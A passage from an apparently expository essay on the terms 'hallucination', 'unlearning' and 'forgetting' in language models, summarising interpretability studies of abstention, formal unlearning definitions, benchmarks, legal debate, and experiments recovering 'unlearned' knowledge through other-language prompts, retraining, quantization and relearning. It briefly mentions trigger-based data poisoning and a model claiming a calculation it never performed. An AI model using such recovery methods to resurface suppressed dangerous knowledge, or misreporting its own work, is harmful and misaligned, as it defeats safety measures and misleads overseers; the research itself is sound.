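The margin is roughly a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and feedforward layers. To find out which of these mattered, the researchers gave each one an adjustable gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. The researchers call components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close "commitment-promoting",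 and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open "abstention-promoting". Together, the two groups made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's components.

Multiplying the output of these components by up to three changed the average error rates as their names suggest:

| Components amplified | Answerable questions on which the margin favoured abstaining | Unanswerable questions on which it favoured answering |
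|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Amplifying the commitment-promoting components much more strongly brought the first kind of error close to zero, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones never eliminated the second kind, even at 1,000 times their normal strength. The commitment-promoting components also tended to be in earlier layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a preference for answering builds up first, and that later contributions towards abstaining are often too weak to reverse it.

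Removing components gave a less tidy result. Without the abstention-promoting components, more replies changed from abstaining to answering (17.1%) than the reverse (7.8%), as expected. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more, and by a wider margin (31.7% against 3.4%). The researchers suggest that these components do the most to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and removing them did lower the AUROC by 0.17. That explanation is plausible, but it makes "commitment-promoting" a doubtful name for them, and a neutral label like McDermott's G0034 would have been safer.

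The separate contributions were more useful for judging answerability before the model added them up. A small classifier trained on them chose correctly between answering and abstaining for 81.4% of questions, compared with about 69% for both the sign of the margin and a similar classifier that used randomly chosen components. Semantic entropy, which measures variation between answers, averaged an AUROC of only 0.53 on this task, but it was designed to predict wrong answers to answerable questions.

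Lindsey and colleagues describe abstaining as Claude's default, which familiar names override. In the ten open models, however, the contributions favoured answering through most of the layers, even when the model finally abstained. These accounts could both be true of the models they describe, because the Claude study traces connections between features on a few prompts, while the study of open models adds up contributions to the final scores. But it is too early to say that chat models in general abstain by default.

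### What the three words would predict

None of these studies found a fault in how the model takes in the question, the kind of fault we would expect if "hallucination" described the mechanism. In the Karpathy case, the features responded to a familiar name as familiar, and the error came from the effect this had on abstention. The "known answer" features wrongly indicated that an answer was available. A defender of the word could describe this as detecting something that wasn't there, but calling it perception would make almost any internal error a hallucination.

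"Confabulation" fits better. It implies a gap, a plausible filling, and no effective check, and the Karpathy error seems to have all three. Clinicians have also found that a gap in memory isn't enough to make a patient confabulate. Similarly, the model lacked an answer to the Batkin and Batson questions and abstained. The comparison is weakest on damage, because a confabulating patient has usually lost some normal function, whereas Claude's circuit for abstaining was intact and another part of the model had inhibited it. The studies also did not establish that the weights lacked the missing fact.

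If a model were producing "bullshit", in the sense of being indifferent to truth, nothing in it connected with the truth would influence whether it answers. The interventions count against this as a general description, because features that distinguish known from unknown names change whether the model answers. However, having the information needed to answer a question doesn't make the answer true. Lindsey and colleagues identified nothing that checked the title against Karpathy's publications once the reply had begun, so "bullshit" may be a fairer word for that part of the process.

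Anthropic's summary for general readers uses all three words, but applies "bullshitting" to a different error. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes gave an answer and claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation. This error is closer to Frankfurt's idea of bullshit than the Karpathy case. However, the researchers' method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it could have missed a calculation.

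### The best-supported description

A mechanistic description of the Karpathy error would be that features responding to a familiar name weakened the features that favour abstaining, so the model began an answer and continued with a title typical of the person's field. The interventions in Claude support each step except the last, which is inferred from the title itself. The evidence from the ten open models supports the more general claim that the scores favoured beginning an answer even though the activations contained information that the question was unanswerable.

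Neither description covers a false statement that a model repeats because its training text contained it. In that case, the topic is familiar and an answer is available, so the reply would be wrong even if the circuit worked perfectly. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, which also leaves out most mistakes in reasoning and inconsistent answers like those about sotorasib. Like Lindsey and colleagues, they concentrate on how a reply begins, so both groups' results provide little evidence about an error in the fifth sentence of a biography that starts correctly.

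A familiar name can't have suppressed abstention in the case of the honeybee citation, because the user asked about a topic and named no author. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics can have the same effect, but the four cases they traced all concern named people.

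## "Unlearning": what the word promises

Engineers use "unlearning" for a change they make to a model after training, so that some of its training data no longer affects it. This technical definition has never guaranteed that the model can't output the data. In ordinary English, though, a person who has unlearned a habit no longer has it, so someone who hears that a chatbot has unlearned a phone number will expect that it can't output the number any more.

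### Where the word comes from

Cao and Yang introduced the term in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (2015) when describing a problem with deleted data. A member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". Google's recommendation service kept sending the owner news about the show even after he deleted the search from his history, because deleting the record didn't undo what the service had computed from it.

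Cao and Yang wanted to reverse such effects completely. They measured completeness by how often the changed system gave the same prediction, right or wrong, as one retrained from scratch without the data. If both systems flagged the same harmless file as malware, for example, that counted as agreement.

For simple systems, unlearning can give exactly the same result as retraining without the deleted data. One common kind of classifier uses counts to estimate how typical a property is of malicious files. If 200 of 1,000 malicious files have it, the estimate is 200/1,000. To unlearn one of those 200 files, the program subtracts one from each count and gets 199/999, the same estimate that retraining would give. For a malware detector called Zozzle, unlearning took less than a second, while retraining took 26 hours. A language model has no such counts, and nobody can find one document's contribution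 to its weights and subtract it.

Part of the motivation was legal. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten". According to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*, this right concerned the results of searches for a person's name. Cao and Yang mention that Google had removed 171,183 links by October of that year. Removing a link hides a page from searchers but does not delete it, so it is closer to suppression than to the complete reversal that Cao and Yang had in mind.

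Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to have organisations erase their personal data. Machine learning researchers often read this right as covering a model trained on the data as well as the data itself. Lawyers and researchers are still debating that reading, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

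### The retrained reference

The definition that most researchers now cite keeps Cao and Yang's comparison but makes it statistical. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in a random order, so two retraining runs that leave out the same documents produce slightly different models, and an edited model can't match both. The definition therefore compares how likely editing and retraining are to produce a model of any given kind.

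Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set it out as follows. Let $D$ be the training data and $S$ the forget set, meaning the examples whose influence is to go. Let $M_{\text{re}}$ be the retrained reference, the model that results from training again on $D$ without $S$, and let $M_{\text{ed}}$ be the edited model. For every set $R$ of possible weights, two conditions must hold:

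$$\Pr[M_{\text{re}} \in R] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{\text{ed}} \in R] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[M_{\text{ed}} \in R] \leq e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{\text{re}} \in R] + \delta$$

This means that any property of the weights must be about as likely in the edited model as in the retrained one. $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and $\delta$ allows a small additional difference. If both are zero, editing and retraining must produce every kind of model equally often.

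Suppose a local politician asks a company to remove her old blog from a model's training data. Let $R$ be the set of all weight settings with which the model correctly names her home town. A few newspaper articles outside the forget set also mention the town, and 20% of models retrained without the blog get it right. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the editing procedure must produce a model that names the town in at least $(0.2 - 0.001)/e^{0.1}$, or 18.0%, of runs and at most $0.2e^{0.1} + 0.001$, or 22.2%. An edit that made the model refuse every question about her would lower this rate to zero and fail the definition.

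A correctly edited model may therefore still answer questions about the deleted data. As Triantafillou and colleagues explain, this kind of edit removes only the knowledge that depended on training on the forget set. Anything the model would have learned from other documents or inferred from general patterns should stay.

Nobody can check the condition directly for a large model, since that would mean retraining it many times. Researchers instead use indirect tests such as the membership inference attack, in which a tester tries to infer from a model's output whether a particular text was in its training data. If the attack works better on the edited model than on one retrained without the text, some influence of the text probably remains. If it doesn't, some influence may still remain, because a better attack might have detected it.

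### Odd examples and typical ones

How much an edit has to change depends on the example. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorization score, due to Vitaly Feldman, that compares models trained with an example to models trained without it. For an input $x$ with the label $y$,

$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[f_{\text{with}}(x) = y] - \Pr[f_{\text{without}}(x) = y]$$

where $f_{\text{with}}$ and $f_{\text{without}}$ are the two kinds of model, and the probabilities cover the randomness of training.

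The training data for a program that labels photographs might include a picture of a cat that somebody has labelled "chair". Models trained with this example output "chair" for it with a probability of, say, 0.95. Models trained without it do so with a probability of 0.02, because nothing else in the data suggests that this cat is a chair. The example's score is the difference, 0.93. For a second photograph, an ordinary cat labelled "cat", the probabilities of the output "cat" are 0.99 and 0.97, so the score is 0.02.

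Removing the influence of the mislabelled photograph greatly changes how the program labels it. Removing the influence of the ordinary one should only lower the probability the program gives to "cat" from 0.99 to 0.97, because it has seen thousands of other cats. In that case, an engineer who did nothing would come close to satisfying the definition.

But suppose the engineer wanted the program to stop recognising cats, and chose the ordinary photograph as an example of one. The right comparison is then a model that never trained on any photograph of a cat, which would give "cat" a probability near zero. The forget set is the same as before, but this goal requires a very large change, while the first required almost none.

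Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the first of these goals "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the second. The names follow a distinction in statistics, where training means reducing a model's error on the examples it is given and learning means doing well on new examples of the same kind. Untraining a forget set $S$ should produce a model that matches one trained on $D$ without $S$. Unlearning should produce a model that matches one trained on $D$ without $S^{\text{full}}$, which contains every example of the concept, even if the engineer supplied only a few of them. If $S$ contains every example, the two goals are the same.

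They also use a second score, cross-influence, which measures how much including one example in training changes the model's prediction for another. If the examples in a forget set have high memorization scores but little cross-influence, untraining them makes the model's predictions for those examples worse and has little effect on its other predictions. If cross-influence is also high, the other predictions get worse too. An engineer who untrains a document correctly may therefore see no effect, a narrow effect or a broad one.

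The distinction affects both the choice of method and the choice of test. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a forget set containing all the corrupted examples failed badly when the set contained only some of them. A method for untraining would not be expected to generalise to corrupted examples that nobody had found. A membership inference attack might find no sign that the model was trained on the forget set, even if the model still had all the dangerous knowledge the set was meant to represent.

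One weakness of their definition of unlearning is that a few examples don't determine a concept. Ten photographs of tabby kittens are examples of tabbies, kittens, cats and pets, and each choice of concept gives a different $S^{\text{full}}$ and so a different model to match. This is one of the reasons they call the definition a sketch. They also exclude broad abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, that don't come from any natural subset of the data. Language models add another difficulty, because researchers who work on them often haven't seen the pretraining data. Those researchers can't list every document from which a model learned about viruses, and they may not know whether it was trained on the forget set they are using.

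### Other edits with the same name

In *Position*, a paper for the July 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon, Jun and No also complain that the word covers too much. But they would reserve "machine unlearning" for the other goal, making an edited model match the retrained reference for a precisely specified forget set.

Yoon and colleagues argue that most other work called unlearning shouldn't have that name, because it controls behaviour according to a policy that somebody has to choose. If engineers want a model to "forget" that Paris is the capital of France, they have to decide whether it should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If they want it to forget how to make bombs, they have to decide how much ordinary chemistry to remove too. The training data doesn't settle either question, which is much the same difficulty as with the tabby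 kittens.

They sort that work into five overlapping categories:

| Category | What engineers change | How a retrained model might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | The weights, so that chosen outputs become less probable | It may still give those outputs some probability |
| Obfuscation | The weights or activations, so that output on the topic becomes vague or unreliable | It may answer confidently from other documents |
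| Editing | The weights, so that the model gives a chosen replacement answer | It has no reason to give that replacement |
| Refusal | The weights, so that the model outputs "I don't know" on the topic | It may answer or guess |
| Filtering | The prompt, the output or the choice of tokens, with the weights left alone | Its weights are different |

Gradient ascent, the usual method of suppression, lowers $\log p$ for the tokens in the forget set, whereas pretraining lowers $-\log p$. Because $\log p$ has no lower bound, the procedure can keep pushing it down, from about −6.9 at a probability of 0.001 to about −13.8 at one in a million, and further. A retrained model might well give the same token a probability of 0.001, but nothing in the method stops the probability from falling below that.

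The backward training can also ruin the model's other output. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes two common precautions. Engineers can add a second term that preserves the model's performance on text they want to keep, or use a related formula, negative preference optimization, which does the damage much more slowly. Both precautions make the method safer, but neither uses the retrained reference as a target.

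One version of obfuscation trains the model to give every token in its vocabulary the same probability whenever the topic comes up, which is 0.001% each for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. This is a strange target, because a model that had never been trained on the politician's birthday would still strongly favour tokens that could begin a date.

Filtering is furthest from the original meaning of "unlearning". A program outside the model might recognise a forbidden question and block it, or change the prompt before the model processes it. If the program misses a question, or someone runs the model without the program, the model gives the old answer.

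Ren and colleagues also sort methods by intention, but into only two groups, those meant to remove information and those meant to suppress it. They put gradient ascent in the removal group because its designers hoped to reverse the effect of training, while Yoon and colleagues classify it as suppression. Ren and colleagues report growing evidence that many methods meant for removal work like suppression. The designers' intention is therefore a poor basis for naming a method, as McDermott argued about calling a loop "UNDERSTAND".

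### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually cite a benchmark score to support the claim that a method unlearns something. Yoon and colleagues examined four benchmarks and found that only some of the scores involve a retrained model.

TOFU, short for "Task of Fictitious Unlearning", defines a forget set and compares the edited model with one retrained without that set. For each question, it calculates how probable the correct answer is relative to wrong ones. A statistical test checks whether these ratios have the same distribution in the two models. This comparison is close to the formal definition of unlearning. However, Yoon and colleagues found that several later papers used TOFU's questions without the retrained model and counted unlearning as successful if the edited model didn't reproduce the answers.

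MUSE scores an unlearning method in six ways, not all of which use a retrained model for comparison. Its privacy test compares how well membership inference attacks work on the edited and retrained models. Its tests for memorised wording and memorised facts use ROUGE-L, which measures how much a model's output overlaps with a reference text, and a lower score counts as better.

RWKU tests whether a model's real-world knowledge can be recovered after unlearning, using fill-in-the-blank questions, ordinary questions and prompts designed to get round a refusal. It has no retrained model for comparison, so it measures how robustly a method suppresses the knowledge. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber security, and a method succeeds if the model gets more of them wrong. It has no forget set in the original sense, since nobody has identified the training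 documents the model learned the answers from.

A low score can even count against a method. Suppose a retrained model's answers to questions about the forget set have an average ROUGE-L of 0.20, because it can predict part of each answer from other documents. One edited model refuses every question and scores 0.01, and another scores 0.21. The first looks better if lower scores are preferred, but the formal definition takes the retrained model as the target, and the second is much closer to it on this measure.

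In Yoon and colleagues' best example, a company trains its model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions from another company's model. The trained model gets better at mathematics in general. The other company objects, and the first has to make its model unlearn the solutions. It could train the model to refuse those particular problems, and a benchmark limited to them would show complete success, but the model would keep the general improvement that made the solutions worth taking.

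Under the formal definition, unlearning must also remove the improvement, but only as far as a retrained model would lack it. If the model solved 40% of new problems before it trained on the solutions and 60% afterwards, and a retrained model solves 40%, then the edited model should also solve about 40%. The slides for the conference talk *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* state that a model retrained without the examples "loses the ability". That is too strong, because the model could have learned some of its mathematics from other data.

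Yoon and colleagues therefore want benchmarks to include new problems that test for such abilities, with the results always compared with the reference. They make the same point about poisoned training data, which an attacker plants to make a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears. A model that no longer reproduces the planted text may still respond to the trigger.

### Opposite uses of one word

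Triantafillou and colleagues and Yoon and colleagues accept the same formal definition for removing a specified set of examples. They give it different names:

| Task | Triantafillou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the influence of one user's messages | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
| Removing dangerous knowledge, using some examples of it | Unlearning | Suppression, obfuscation or another policy-defined goal |

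The sentence "this method is suited to unlearning but not to deleting user data" makes sense in the first vocabulary but contradicts itself in the second. Triantafillou and colleagues' revised version cites Yoon and colleagues as having a similar motivation but a different perspective, but doesn't mention that "unlearning" refers to different tasks in the two proposals. If both catch on, readers will have to check which one a paper follows. "Untraining" is the safer word for removing specific examples, because nobody uses it for anything else.

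Both groups consider whether qualifiers, as in "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", would be enough. Triantafillou and colleagues think they would not. If deleting a photograph happened to remove a whole concept, it would be unclear whether "data unlearning" referred to the method, because the engineer supplied data, or to the result. Yoon and colleagues are more willing to accept qualifiers if each one commits researchers to a particular reference and a matching test. That seems a reasonable compromise, and it would also work for Triantafillou and colleagues' two goals, since each has its own reference.

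Triantafillou and colleagues argue that if papers shared definitions of "unlearning" instead of each choosing its own, it would be easier to compare results and choose suitable tests. The misuse of TOFU supports their argument, because those later papers used a benchmark for one goal to report on another.

Yoon and colleagues also respond to critics who think the retrained reference is the wrong target. They agree that companies often need only to stop a model from revealing something, but they wouldn't call that unlearning, and they warn that the information may come back under different prompts or after further training.

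Critics can also object that a retrained model may be worse for everyone. If the politician's blog was the only source for her birthday, a model retrained without it will tend to make up a date, as Kalai and colleagues describe for facts a model never saw. A correct deletion can therefore replace a private fact with a factuality error. Yoon and colleagues accept this, but reply that matching the reference was never meant to guarantee accuracy, and that a company that wants its model to abstain is adding its own policy. Their reply is consistent, but in making it they concede that the formal definition may not describe what the politician wants.

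The objection from cost is harder to answer. Retraining a leading model to check one deletion would be far too expensive, and the developer may no longer have the full training data in usable form. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a version of the model saved before it trained on the forget set, or a smaller model retrained without it. A saved version is a good substitute if the data was added late, during fine-tuning, but a poor one if the data was a web page used in pretraining. In that case, a researcher can describe how the edit changed the model's output but has little basis for claiming that the edited model matches one retrained without the page.

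### What law and policy ask for

Neither group asks whether a precise meaning would satisfy a regulator. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) take up that question in the shorter version of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, presented at NeurIPS. They distinguish between removing data from a model and suppressing content in its output, and argue that neither can be relied on to produce what lawmakers hope for. Bogen and colleagues give the details in the extended version.

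An engineer can delete a picture of Spider-Man from a dataset and retrain the model, but can't delete the character in the same way, because he also appears in photographs of children in costume and because a model can combine what it learned from other pictures. The developers of CommonCanvas, a program that generates images, trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences. These included people's own photographs from places like Disney World, but no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. CommonCanvas is therefore already equivalent to the reference model, one retrained without those copyrighted pictures, yet it still produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when given the prompt "Mickey Mouse".

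The same thing can happen with private facts. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without any of one person's data. A user types in that person's address and other public details about her. The model still exposes her by producing a correct statement about her health, which it derives from the prompt and its training data on many similar people.

They also ask what counts as a person's data. If a man wants his pictures deleted, the forget set could include only portraits of him, or family photographs as well, or every street scene with him in the background. The formal definition takes the forget set as given, so it doesn't help with this choice.

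Suppression has different limits. To stop a system from showing Spider-Man, a filter has to recognise him, so the system keeps information about him even if the model has none. The filter would also need to separate unlawful copies from lawful parodies. In United States copyright law, infringement depends partly on whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, which courts judge case by case and no program can calculate. A filter strict enough to catch every infringing image would probably block many lawful ones. If a law required a company to remove someone's data from a model, adding a filter would presumably not satisfy it, however well the filter worked.

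The appropriate kind of edit depends on the complaint. Someone who never agreed to the use of her data may not care what the model outputs, and retraining without the data would fully resolve her complaint. Someone worried about exposure needs suppression, and removal alone might not help her. The European court's decisions have tended towards suppression. In 2019 it ruled that Google should stop showing certain results to searchers in EU countries, without necessarily deleting anything from its storage. The "right to be forgotten", as the court applied it there, is closer to what Yoon and colleagues call suppression than to the deletion they would call unlearning.

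Bogen and colleagues discuss another legal use, in which retraining serves as evidence. An artist claims that a model's output copies her painting. The company retrains the model without the painting, gets a similar output, and argues that the painting can't have been the cause. Bogen and colleagues think this reasoning is wrong, since copies of the painting or works based on it may remain in the data. A different output wouldn't prove the artist's claim either, because two models trained on identical data can give different outputs for the same prompt.

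These arguments are mostly conceptual. One case like CommonCanvas is enough to show that removing data doesn't guarantee anything about output, but the arguments don't show how often removal fails. Bogen and colleagues allow that removing data may make similar output less likely, and expect courts and regulators to settle for reasonable efforts. For suppression, they suggest that a regulator would judge the effort by how hard it is to extract the information from the model afterwards.

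## "Forgetting": whether the information has left the weights

Since 2023, several groups have tested how hard it is to recover information from a model after engineers have tried to make it "forget". Engineers use the word when they deliberately train a model to stop reproducing a book, and also when a model gets worse at an old task because they trained it on a new one. Both uses suggest that the information has left the weights. The word doesn't strictly imply this, since people sometimes remember a name an hour after forgetting it, but someone who asks a company to make its model forget her phone number wants the number to be unrecoverable.

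### Three ways to change the weights

Gradient ascent reverses the pretraining update on the forget set. It pushes down the score of each correct token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. At a probability of 0.99 the push is 0.01, and at 0.001 it is 0.999. The push therefore grows as the probability falls, and is strongest when the probability is already near zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent quickly reduced the model's general performance to zero and turned its output into gibberish, which they call "catastrophic collapse".

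Their alternative, negative preference optimization, multiplies each push by a factor that shrinks as the answer becomes less probable:

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}, \qquad r = \frac{p}{p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the answer's probability in the original model and $\beta$ is a setting. At the start, $r$ and the factor are both 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. If $\beta$ is 1 and the probability of a one-token answer has fallen from 0.99 to 0.001, the factor is about 0.002 and cuts the push from 0.999 to about 0.002. Zhang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that progress towards collapse is exponentially slower than with gradient ascent. But both methods only lower output probabilities, and a change to the weights can do that without altering the place where the model stores the answer.

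Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the activations in the middle of the model. Training changes the weights so that forbidden text produces activations close to a random direction $u$ at one chosen layer, while other text produces much the same activations as before. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

$$\|h(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

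where $h$ gives the activations of the edited model and $h_0$ those of the original, $x_f$ is text on the forbidden topic, $x_r$ is text to keep, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are settings. On the forbidden topic, the later layers receive something like noise.

Researchers disagree about what RMU is for. Ren and colleagues class it as a method meant to suppress knowledge. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) write in *TULIP* that such methods aim to remove the knowledge itself. The formula can't settle the question, because it specifies what the activations should look like but not what other information remains in the weights.

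### The Harry Potter experiment

In the best-known early attempt, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) wanted more than low probabilities for the text. They wanted to make Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model behave as if it had never trained on J. K. Rowling's novels. They rejected plain gradient ascent because most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly damages the model's handling of "my name is". And if the model has to name Harry's best friend, lowering the probability of "Ron" just makes "Hermione" the most likely answer.

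They therefore needed a replacement for each token, namely the one that a model without the books would have predicted. They estimated it in two ways. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and looked for tokens whose scores $v$ had risen:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max(0,\; v_{\text{copy}} - v_{\text{original}})$$

They set $\alpha$ to 5. Suppose "Ron" scores 8 in the original and 9 in the copy, while "her" scores 6 in both. The formula lowers "Ron" to 3 and leaves "her" at 6, so "her" becomes the new target. Second, they had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 substitutions, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the model on the text with these substitutions and used its predictions as targets for the original text. Fine-tuning on the combined targets took about one GPU-hour, compared with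 more than 184,000 for pretraining.

The edited model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". The probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to practically zero. A score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on general benchmarks dropped only slightly. Eldan and Russinovich concluded that they had effectively erased the model's ability to "generate or recall" Harry Potter content.

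They had already found some leaks. The model still completed a sentence about an insult in the wizarding world with "Mudblood", and its list of fictional schools still included Hogwarts, though it credited the school to a "Harry Hex" series by somebody else. They guessed that the leaks remained because their forget set didn't cover parts of the Harry Potter world outside the books, such as merchandise and the theme park. They acknowledged that a more determined attempt might find knowledge their prompts had missed, and released the model so other people could try.

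Other people soon found more. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking in Russian who Harry Potter was produced a correct answer that named Rowling. The tables in *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) include one reply that Rowling did not write the Harry Potter series and another that no such series exists. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argues in its subtitle that removing Harry Potter is "harder than reported".

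The Russian answer is the most telling because the question contained none of the facts in the reply, so they must have come from the weights. "Forgot" is a poor word for a model that gives the right answer in one language and denies it in another. Eldan and Russinovich's description of their goal is better. They wanted to break the link between the name "Harry Potter" and words such as "magic", and they broke it for many English prompts.

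### Retraining on some facts to recover others

A clever question can show that information is still there, but the failure of a hundred clever questions doesn't show that it has gone. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a more systematic test, starting from a strict definition. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it had been founded in 1949 and that the training text had reported that year. If an edit really removes the date, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. Formally, with $\theta$ for the original weights, $U(\theta)$ for the edited ones and $Y$ for the true answer,

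$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

The quantity $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when seeing the weights gives no help in guessing the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B to unlearn the years of 785 twentieth-century events. They then retrained the edited model on 628 of the events and tested it on the other 157. Learning when one treaty was signed doesn't reveal when an unrelated flight took place. So if the model gets better at the 157 events, the retraining can't have taught it those years, and the edited weights must have contained them.

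The study tested three methods: gradient ascent with an added term to protect other abilities, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Models were trained to unlearn facts written as plain sentences, then tested on those facts with four-option multiple-choice questions. For facts from pretraining, retraining brought the edited models back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This was true of every method, as long as the edit had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

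The 88% recovery rate, which is accuracy after retraining as a share of the original accuracy, includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, random guessing at 25% accuracy would already give a recovery rate of $25/80$, or 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 70%, which closes 83% of the gap between guessing and the original. Retraining still restored a large share of the years even when RMU was applied so strongly that accuracy on the material meant to be kept fell to 25%.

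The results were different for facts that the model had learned late. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on made-up names and birth years, then unlearned them. The recovery rate was again high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model that had never trained on the birth years, and its best accuracy was 31.2%. So the latter two methods may well have removed most or all of this information. It was also much easier to remove than pretrained facts, perhaps because fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining. A benchmark such as TOFU, in which a model is fine-tuned on invented biographies that engineers then try to remove, could make a method look better than it would be on pretrained facts.

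Recovering information shows that it was still in the weights, but failing to recover it doesn't show that it was gone, since a model might hide each fact separately. To see how serious this problem was, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still held its facts after unlearning. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned years fell to 35%, while accuracy on similar ones stayed at 82%. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned years back to 83%.

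### Answers that return when the weights are rounded

Quantization is a routine way of making a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a different team from the one behind negative preference optimization, found that it can undo unlearning. A simple version rounds each weight $w$ to a multiple of a step size:

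$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

In their example, the largest weight is 200, so the step is 25 with $N = 4$ bits and about 1.56 with 8. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 40 to 43. With 4 bits, both values round to 50 and the change disappears, but with 8 bits they round to about 40.6 and 43.8, so the change remains. A small change can still matter at 4 bits if it crosses a rounding boundary, as a move from 12 to 13 would, but most small changes don't. Unlearning methods are designed to make small changes because larger ones damage the rest of the model.

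Some of the experiments used the Harry Potter novels as the forget set. The researchers gave each model the start of a passage and scored how far its continuation overlapped with the real one:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, with a term to protect other text | 13.0 | 75.6 |
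| Negative preference optimization, with the same term | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, the two edited models with protection look almost the same as the one that never trained on the novels, but after rounding they look much more like the original model. Rounding supplies no text, so the edited weights must still have contained what was needed to reproduce the passages. The result is therefore clearer evidence on this point than any retraining experiment. Averaged over the methods that protect other text, the edited models at full precision kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, compared with 83% at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits restored little. Gradient ascent on its own passed the test only because it had damaged the model so badly that it also scored zero on the material it was supposed to keep.

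### Models that never had the data

The second row of the table is the most useful comparison, because that model never learned the text. Its overlap isn't zero, since any fluent continuation will share some words with the real one.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the TOFU biographies of 200 invented authors, and a second copy on the same biographies without the 5% in the forget set. The second copy still predicted 61% of the tokens in the answers it hadn't been trained on, presumably because grammar and the question determine many of them.

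Filtering of this kind is the strongest basis for saying that information isn't in the weights, but it has limits. In both experiments the researchers filtered only the fine-tuning data, so the model could have already learned a famous book or a common fact in pretraining. Filtering the pretraining data means training a new model from scratch, which Deeb and Roger consider impractical for removing dangerous knowledge from a model that already exists. A model can also still produce what it can piece together from the remaining documents, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse.

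### Collapsed output and intact activations

Accuracy can fall almost to nothing while the inside of the model changes very little. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, gave the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B a run of 100 requests to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, using gradient ascent. In the first row below they used a moderate learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and in the second a rate six times as high. Afterwards they briefly retrained the model on the forget set:

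| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy: original, unlearned, retrained | Accuracy on text to keep: original, unlearned, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 78.9%, 9.1%, 80.0% | 65.5%, 6.2%, 65.0% |
| High | 78.9%, 0.0%, 2.1% | 65.5%, 0.0%, 1.8% |

The recovery to 80.0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the retraining used the same texts that the model was supposed to have lost. Deeb and Roger object to such tests for this reason. The last column is more convincing, because accuracy on the text to keep recovered from 6.2% to 65.0% even though the retraining included none of that text. The ability must have survived in the weights in some form. Xu and colleagues also found in their main experiments that retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

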